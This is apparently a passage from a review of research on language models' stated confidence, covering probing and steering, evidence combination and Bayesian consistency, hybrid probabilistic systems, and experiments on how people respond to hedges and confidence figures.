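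In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted two probes to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for each quantity and found average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected for unrelated sets of directions.

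Miao and Ungar then changed the stated confidence by steering, or adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it writes. They derived the direction by comparing a model's activations when it stated high and low confidence on the same question. On mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, and steering could lower it to 18% or raise it to 86%.

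To improve calibration, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem, then steered the model by the amount that would make it state that estimate. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures compare the average of 50 stated confidences with the success rate in 50 attempts, so they are not comparable with the single-response results above.

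Miao and Ungar conclude that a model is overconfident because its stated confidence fails to reflect information it already contains about whether its answer is right. The probe's success supports part of this conclusion. But the researchers fitted the probe using records of right and wrong answers, and they could have shown its estimate to the user without steering. The probe also worked before the model had begun its answer, so it may mostly detect which kinds of problem the model tends to get wrong, rather than errors in a particular solution.

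They also report that the directions for accuracy and confidence are opposed when one prompt asks for both a solution and a confidence level. The cosine similarity reached −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is doubtful because their prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore does not contradict Yoon and colleagues, whose models stated their confidence after reasoning at length.

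### When the model computes its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model works out its confidence when the prompt requests it or earlier, while answering. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The text contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence level. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

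The researchers took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the line break after a high-confidence answer to another question. The model's stated confidence fell, although the second question and its answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence did not produce these shifts, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model.

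Another experiment blocked information from passing between particular parts of the text. When the model was about to write its confidence, blocking its direct access to the question and answer changed about 10% of its responses, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its direct access to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking information about the answer from reaching the line break had a similar effect, but in earlier layers. These results suggest that the model evaluates its answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result just afterwards and retrieves it when asked. Kumaran and colleagues think this is the main route but not the only one, since each block left most responses unchanged.

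The stored evaluation also contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities jointly explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Even with this extra information, stated confidence was no more accurate than the answer's average token probability (AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75).

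### Is the number only imitated human talk?

In the swap experiment, the confidence a model stated depended on an internal state that it had formed from its answer before anyone asked for a confidence level. Xiong and colleagues suggested that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. The experiment rules out the simple version of this explanation, in which a model writes "95%" regardless of its answer, only because such numbers usually follow answers in its training text.

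Imitation remains a good explanation for the range of confidence levels that models state. The models that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested rarely went below 50%, even for wrong answers, but training could change that range. In the Gemma 3 4B experiment, 2,000 examples were enough to replace near-constant high confidence with a split between 5% and 95%. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained models only to state a confidence level, but the models also began to write longer answers and check their work when their confidence was low.

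The stored evaluation could be a subtler kind of imitation. A model may have learned from human writing which kinds of answer people give confidently, and it could judge whether its own answer is one of them as it responds. The swap experiment would then have the same result, and the stated number would depend on the answer but not much on whether it was true. Kim and Kang's experiment, described in the previous section, gives this some support, because the confidence of the small models they tested depended more on the form of an answer than on whether it was correct.

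## Whether language models combine evidence consistently

MYCIN, PROSPECTOR and belief networks each had a written procedure for combining several uncertain findings into one conclusion. A language model has no such procedure that a user can inspect. Even if it states good probabilities for single questions, its answers to related questions may be inconsistent with each other.

### A diagnosis with two symptoms

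Suppose 10% of patients with a certain complaint have a disease. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4. A rash occurs in 60% and 10%, a ratio of 6. If the two symptoms are conditionally independent, Bayes' theorem gives these results:

| What the doctor knows | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom checked | 1:9 | 10% |
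| Fever | 4:9 | 31% |
| Rash | 6:9 | 40% |
| Fever and rash | 24:9 | 73% |

Suppose a model states 31% for fever and 40% for a rash, but 35% for both, as if it had averaged them. It would pass a calibration test that used one symptom at a time. Including patients with both symptoms would expose the error, but a model that ignored the symptoms and stated the 10% base rate for everyone would still pass.

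A consistent reasoner has to meet several conditions, and researchers can check them without knowing who is ill:

- The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. If the disease has a probability of 73%, its absence has 27%. This is the step that MYCIN's expert refused to take for streptococcus.
- The order of the evidence does not matter. Multiplying the odds by 4 and then 6 is the same as multiplying by 6 and then 4, whereas MYCIN's original definition of a certainty factor could give different answers.
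- Repeated evidence counts once. A second note of the same thermometer reading should leave the probability at 31%, not raise it to 64%.
- The present probability equals the average of the probabilities that could follow the next finding. A patient with fever has a 25.4% chance of a rash. The probability of disease would be 72.7% with the rash and 16.5% without it, and 0.254 × 72.7% + 0.746 × 16.5% = 30.8%.

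The last condition, the law of total probability, also means that a consistent reasoner cannot predict which way its own belief will move. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this to test whether a model's first opinion predicts how that opinion changes after more reasoning or evidence. A model is entrenching its opinion if it tends to become more favourable to claims it already favoured.

A reasoner can meet all these conditions and still be wrong, for example by starting from a bad prior. But if its probabilities are inconsistent, at least some of them must be wrong. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set is closer to the true frequencies.

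### Probabilities that do not add up

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "rainy and cold" and "rainy or cold". They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero. For instance, the chance of rain, plus the chance of cold without rain, minus the chance of rain or cold, must be zero.

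The results differed from zero in a pattern that psychologists had already seen in people. Sums with as many additions as subtractions were close to zero, while those with more additions were too high. One explanation is that each judgement is pulled towards 50%. Suppose the true chances in the example are 40%, 20% and 60%, and a model's estimates are 80% of the true figure plus 10 points. Its estimates are then 42%, 26% and 58%, and the sum is 10 points instead of zero. Passing the test of a claim and its negation is therefore weak evidence of consistency, because the same model would pass it with estimates of 42% for rain and 58% for no rain.

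The larger models in each family deviated less, but none was fully consistent. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) similarly found that larger and more capable base models follow the theorem more closely when they revise probabilities.

The best models of 2026 are much more consistent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models obey the law of total probability when they must infer a hidden fact. In one item, the model estimates the chance that a textile plant will close. Three sources have reported on the plant, and the model can judge whether each source is careful or careless only from that source's record. A newspaper with a poor record reports that the plant will stay open. The correct chance that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance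 if it is careless, which gives 30.7% overall. Potash asked for each of these figures in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one its other answers implied.

The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points and a gap of 0.8 is about 19.

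| Model | All items | One hidden fault, described in words | Several linked claims, numbers given | Several linked claims, described in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

All four models did well when there was a single hidden fault, so turning words such as "usually" into numbers was not the main difficulty. The larger gaps came from claims that are true only if several linked statements are all true. Simple checks again did not reveal the problem, because every model's probabilities for the possible hidden facts added up to nearly 1.

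Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini's largely persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning did not improve consistency, whether compared across models or across wordings of the same question.

These gaps can warn of errors because we can measure them without knowing the right answer. Answers with gaps above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as those with gaps below 0.1. Part of this difference is automatic, because two answers that disagree cannot both be right. The answer built from parts was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so Potash's results do not support always trusting it.

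Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the amount of evidence. They showed models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. In separate prompts, they asked for a decision under various penalties for error. With no features or one, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort made no serious mistakes. Models that had handled these simple cases perfectly made mistakes with three and five features, mainly because their probability estimates were inaccurate.

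Some of these errors may have been reasonable disagreements about which assumptions to make, since Bayes' theorem determines only what follows from them. The correct answer depended only on how many features were present, a rule that was not in the prompt. When Sun and colleagues instead took the correct answer from past cases with exactly the same features, the errors shrank.

### Order and repetition

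The order of evidence still affects some models. In an experiment in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers put the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of otherwise neutral items. Four models changed their belief more when it came first. In one of them, Qwen3, reasoning before answering reduced the effect by the equivalent of moving a probability from 50% to 53%. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that a language model could reach different final estimates when the same observations came in a different order, while a standard statistical method always reached the same estimate.

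The order of the questions matters too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), both models tested gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether researchers asked how likely the evidence was before or after asking for the prior and posterior. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model's figures in Bayes' theorem, because the inputs depend on the order of the questions.

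Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) ran the most precise test of repeated evidence in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Two sources each send three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from the same source count as three pieces of evidence if their errors are independent and as one if they are copies. The correct weight can be calculated for cases in between. The prompt told the models exactly how the reports were related.

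Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right weights. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight throughout. The last two columns apply the weights to a fact that starts at 50% and then gets three agreeing reports from one source.

| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct weight | Haiku's weight | Correct probability | Probability implied by Haiku's weight |
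|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 3.9 | 86% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 74% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 69% | 79% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 2.9 | 65% | 86% |

Haiku therefore treated three copies almost as if they were three independent reports. But at the two middle levels, GPT-6 Luna gave three agreeing reports less weight than it should have given one. Both models ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sol used a low level of reasoning, which may partly explain the difference.

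A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. Opus and Sol followed this instruction perfectly, but their answers got worse when the reports were independent, because they discarded good evidence. Haiku's answers also got worse when the reports were independent, but improved when they were copies. A developer therefore has to know how a model already treats repeated reports before trying to correct it.

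Outside such experiments, nobody tells a model how its sources are related. A model that reads five news stories has to infer whether they all come from one press release. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train models to allow for shared sources, but the method requires someone to supply the links between reports. The paper also cites Naphade's finding that paraphrases of one piece of evidence can outweigh independent evidence. Models can also create the repetition themselves. According to *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), Qwen3.5-122B sometimes counts the same record several times within its own reasoning.

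### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

One way to supply the missing procedure is to train a model on the output of a program that follows it. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user wanted. Each simulated user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and the assistant has five rounds to work them out.

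The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, first treats all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely. After each round, it uses Bayes' theorem to shift probability towards the sets that fit the user's choice. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most language models hardly improved with more rounds. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

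Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. For comparison, they trained the same models on the flights the users wanted. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
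| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant is often wrong, but it is a better teacher than one that is always right because its guesses are based on the evidence available. In the first rounds, nobody could infer the right answer from that evidence, so a model trained on right answers learns to make choices the evidence doesn't support.

The training carried over to tasks it had not included. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on real products in an online shop, where a Bayesian program would be hard to write. With 500 human users, the trained models kept improving from round to round and outperformed the Bayesian Assistant, which is built on the assumption that people always choose according to their preferences.

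Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what Gemma had learned. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant made the same choice as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version. The researchers could also read approximate beliefs about the user's preferences from the model's activations. When they transferred these beliefs from the first version to the second, the second agreed with the Bayesian Assistant more often, though still less often than the first.

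The trained models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian Assistant did, so they imitated its choices better than its uncertainty. Sun and colleagues' training results also suggest that estimating probabilities and making good decisions are partly separate skills. Models rewarded for accurate probabilities got better at estimating them but did not always make better decisions, and rewarding good decisions did not improve the probabilities.

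### A hybrid, step by step

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a hybrid in which the language model only supplies the inputs and a conventional program does the arithmetic. In one example from its prompts, the question is whether a one-foot or a six-foot charging cord makes it easier to move around with a phone. Suppose the phone is charging from a power bank in the user's pocket. The fitted percentages below are made up to show the method.

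1. The model writes sentences about situations that would favour each cord, then summarizes them as factors. Here the charger is portable or fixed, the user carries it or leaves it somewhere, and the user stays close to it or moves over a wide area.
2. The model classifies each value of a factor by the answer it supports. The program starts with a probability of 75% for the short cord if the value supports it, 25% if it supports the long cord and 50% if it is neutral.
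3. The program draws 128 combinations that specify every factor, and the model rates each in words. For a portable charger carried by a user who stays close, the example rating for the short cord is "likely", which a fixed scale converts to 80%.
4. The program adjusts the starting percentages until they reproduce the ratings as closely as possible.
5. The model reads the case and picks out the values it implies. The charger is portable and the user carries it, but nothing shows how far the user moves.
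6. The program calculates the answer for each possible value of the unknown factor and averages the results.

To combine the percentages $p_1, p_2, \dots$ for the separate factors, the program uses the formula

$$P = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)}$$

This is Bayes' theorem for independent evidence and a prior of 50%, with $p_j/(1-p_j)$ as the likelihood ratio of each factor. Three factors at 75% each have a ratio of 3, so together they give odds of 27:1, or 96%. The model's rating was 80%, or 4:1. Lowering the three factors equally to match that rating brings each to about 61%, a ratio of 1.59. In the power bank case, the answer is then 80% if the user stays close and 61% if the user moves over a wide area, so the final probability for the short cord is about 71%.

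Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 pairs of conditions that support the same conclusion. Human raters judged which condition in each pair supported it more strongly, or whether they were equal. Each system estimated the probability of the conclusion from one condition at a time, and the researchers checked whether the order of the two probabilities matched the raters' judgement. The score is roughly the share of pairs a system got right. BIRD scored 0.59 with either Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. GPT-4 scored 0.29 when it stated probabilities after step-by-step reasoning, which is below the 0.33 expected from random guessing.

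GPT-4 probably did worse than chance because of ties. Models tend to state round numbers, and two conditions that both get 80% count as equal, but the raters judged only 12% of the pairs equal. When GPT-4 compared the two conditions directly and picked the stronger one, it scored 0.54. Much of BIRD's advantage may therefore come from making finer distinctions rather than from having more information about the conditions.

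BIRD's advantage was small when the task was only to choose the more likely outcome. With Llama 3.1, it was right 74.3%, 73.0% and 92.3% of the time on three sets of questions, compared with 72.6%, 71.5% and 90.8% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With Llama 2, it did worse than step-by-step reasoning on two of the three sets. These figures exclude cases where the model could not match the condition to any factor. For Llama 3.1, such cases made up 19% to 34% of the questions, depending on the set.

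Neither test shows whether conclusions assigned a probability of 71% are true 71% of the time. The raters judged only the order of the probabilities. Feng and colleagues did not ask for absolute figures because seven people in a pilot study could not agree on them.

### Which numbers can be traced

A user who doubts the 71% can follow the calculation back to its inputs, which is impossible with a figure that a model simply writes. But the inputs have very different origins:

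| Part of the calculation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The prior of 50% | The researchers' assumption |
| "Likely" means 80% | The researchers' scale |
| The list of factors | The model |
| Which answer each value supports, and how strongly | The model's judgements, adjusted by the program |
| Which values the case implies | The model |
| Equal chances for the values of an unknown factor | The researchers' assumption |
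| The final 71% | Arithmetic |

Feng and colleagues examined cases that BIRD with Llama 2 got wrong and ordinary reasoning got right. They attributed 57% to factors that did not cover the whole condition, 30% to matching the condition to the wrong values and only 13% to the calculated probability. A user can correct such errors by adding a factor or changing a percentage, much as MYCIN's experts could edit a rule.

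BIRD shares MYCIN's problem with related evidence. A charger that someone carries must be portable, so two of the three factors in the example overlap. Fitting the percentages to ratings of complete combinations reduces the double counting but cannot represent how one factor depends on another. *ANCHOR* (2026), a successor, groups overlapping factors and adds a belief network with links between them. The network's starting probabilities still come from a language model.

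Hybrid systems can use better numbers where records exist. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that can fill the same table of disease and symptom probabilities either by counting cases in 1.03 million simulated patient records from the DDXPlus dataset, which cover 49 diseases, or by asking a language model. The program treats both sets of numbers identically, so a physician who sees only the final probability can't tell which kind produced it. Even the counted figures need care, because the patients are simulated. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) divides the work similarly, with a language model that talks to the patient and a belief network that updates the probabilities of the possible diseases.

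A language model's guesses can still be useful when data are scarce. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) tested models as a source of probabilities for existing belief networks. Combining the models' estimates with data gave more accurate probabilities than the data alone. The language model supplies probabilities as geologists did for PROSPECTOR, but here each new record can correct them.

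## How people respond to stated confidence

An accurate confidence level is useful only if readers understand it and act on it. MYCIN attached fixed phrases to ranges of its confidence scores. Most chatbots answer in ordinary prose, so readers must judge from the text how far to trust it. In experiments, people respond to hedges, labels and percentages, but do not reliably make better decisions as a result.

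### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimate the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, the answers came with the model's ordinary explanations. The researchers also computed each model's confidence from its token probabilities but did not show readers this measure.

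| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this overestimate, because the researchers chose many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only about half of them right.

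In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident, and also when the explanation was longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

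The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the model's own confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low token probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. But when readers chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, matched wording did not make those answers more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, readers went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

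### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were free to search the web. One group had no AI help, and the others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. For two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems").

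First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Participants without AI help were the most accurate, at 74.2%. Nearly all of them searched the web, and half of the system's answers were wrong.

The table shows how often participants' final answers were right. The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

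| What participants saw | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers from a system that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

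Because the hedges were random, they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more careful with a system that was wrong half the time. The same caution could lower people's accuracy with a better system. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 when the system was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would change their accuracy by 0.9 × (−3.0) + 0.1 × 8.4 = −1.9 points. With the impersonal hedge, the change would be −9.0 points.

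Blanket hedging leads people to reject good answers along with bad ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier work in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges also lowered people's desire to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues advise regulators not to impose blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there is more research.

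### What "likely" means to different readers

Small changes of wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". Each experiment had only 25 participants, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is four people, but the difference between the extremes is clear.

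Words remain vague even when an organisation defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities from 66% to 100% and "unlikely" for those from 0 to 33%. A doctor who should treat an infection when its probability is above 10% cannot tell from "unlikely" whether to treat it. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, cite studies from medicine, weather forecasting and climate reporting in which readers understood such words differently from what the writers meant. They also note that people like to express uncertainty in words but prefer to receive it in numbers.

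Bodenberger and Thommes tested whether stating a probability as a number or a phrase affects decisions. They gave 200 people in the UK lottery tickets that paid £2 for a win and nothing for a loss. Some people learned the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and others as a phrase, such as "likely". Each person then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. When the chance was medium or high, people who had read a phrase asked for less, even if they later translated the phrase into the intended number. Bodenberger and Thommes explain that these people could not be sure they had understood the phrase correctly, and people tend to dislike bets with unclear odds.

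Mandel and Irwin's experiment, described in the first section, also supported using numbers, but readers can misunderstand percentages too. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, most of whom preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". The users disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Someone who thinks "85%" means the answer has been checked will probably check it less than someone who expects such answers to be wrong 15% of the time.

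Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, a physics calculation or the dose of a drug. Some saw a confidence level that was unrelated to whether the answer was right. It appeared as a high or low label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a chat bubble, or a sentence accompanied by sources. Others saw only sources or no indicator. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same small amount.

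Participants gave percentages the lowest trust ratings, significantly below labels, though this difference was also small. This is evidence against the worry that people trust a figure more just because it is precise. The interviews suggest a different danger, that people trust a figure for the wrong reason.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. The answer's correctness mattered far more, although trust fell further on average when the stated confidence had been high. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a similar finding by Rechkemmer and Yin, that people's acceptance of answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on stated confidence. A few confident errors may therefore lead users to ignore later confidence levels, including accurate ones.

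### Do models use hedging words consistently?

If a model used "perhaps" only when it was 90% confident, its users could learn to read the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions for this kind of consistency. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by how well the sentence agreed with other sampled answers, then averaged this over all sentences containing a given hedge.

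These averages predicted the model's confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16. On other sets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A user who learned what "I think" meant on one kind of question would often misread it on another.

A model's different hedges also reflected nearly the same confidence. Within a set of questions, the confidence behind them typically varied by only 8% to 29% of its average. Most models kept their hedges in a similar order of confidence from one set to the next, partly because the researchers counted "no hedge" as an option and it reliably went with high confidence. Without it, the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

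A reader can learn something from whether a model hedges, but usually not much from which hedge it uses. Larger models used hedges more consistently across subjects, but distinguished less between one hedge and another. Liu and Cohan compared the hedges with how consistent a model's answers were, so even a perfect match would not show that the answers were right.

### Medical decisions

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang's *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested more detailed displays, using a design similar to Kim and colleagues'. Its 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them.

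| Display | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 66% | 67% |
| One stated figure for the whole answer | 62% | 66% |
| A stated figure for each step of the reasoning | 65% | 67% |
| Shading on each word, from token probabilities | 65% | 73% |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy. Word-by-word shading made people agree with the model more. Step-by-step figures made people check less, with web searches on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. The researchers suspect that the model's figures were too confident on wrong answers to be much help, and that the questions were too hard for some participants.

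There is less evidence from professionals. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with help from an image classifier, which is not a language model. When the classifier's confidence was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no confidence score. The score may have caused these differences, but images that were difficult for the classifier were probably difficult for the clinicians too, and they always completed the round without scores first.

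Their abstract describes a substantial rise in trust at high scores, but in the results this rise is not statistically significant. The finding that high scores made diagnoses less accurate is also doubtful. The results list a 1.5 percentage point drop in accuracy at high scores as significant but an 8.7 point drop at low scores as not significant, which suggests a possible misprint.

Citations, another sign of reliability, strongly affect whether physicians accept a language model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 77% of the time if it had a supporting citation and 34% of the time if it did not. But physicians resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when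 it had a citation, compared with 92% when it did not. High stated confidence might also make physicians more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, but this study did not test that.

Other specialists ignore good advice even when it isn't hedged. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists switched to an AI system's correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases. They resisted its incorrect advice in 487 of 569. More hedging would probably do little good for specialists this sceptical, but well-founded high confidence might help them accept more correct advice.

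Trainee general practitioners in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, said they mostly used language models to confirm a diagnosis they had already made. One spoke of "a false sense of security" when the model agreed. The trainees also noticed that models could sound very certain and reveal their limitations only when challenged.

### When to show confidence

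Showing confidence only where it could change a decision can reduce these drawbacks. If an answer is worth acting on above 90% confidence, the reader will do the same thing at 95% as at 99%, but a warning at 70% could prompt the reader to check. The subject also matters. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment or games.

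Kim and colleagues found little sign that hedging some answers leads people to assume the others are certain. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the impersonal group were right about as often as people who never saw hedges (32.8% and 33.0%), and people in the first-person group were right more often (43.6%). But half the answers in those two groups had hedges, and people might react differently if hedges were rare.

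Developers do not know each reader's threshold, which is a harder problem. Showing a confidence figure on request would let readers apply their own thresholds, but probably few would ask for it. In the same survey, asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how the system had arrived at its confidence level. Such explanations might correct misreadings, but they do not necessarily change how sure people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI system was more certain (about 5.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale), but explaining the system's uncertainty did not change their confidence.

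The evidence better supports giving readers a way to check doubtful answers. Participants in Kim and colleagues' first-person group reported using their own web searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study could recognize doubtful answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, but could replace them only with what they already knew.
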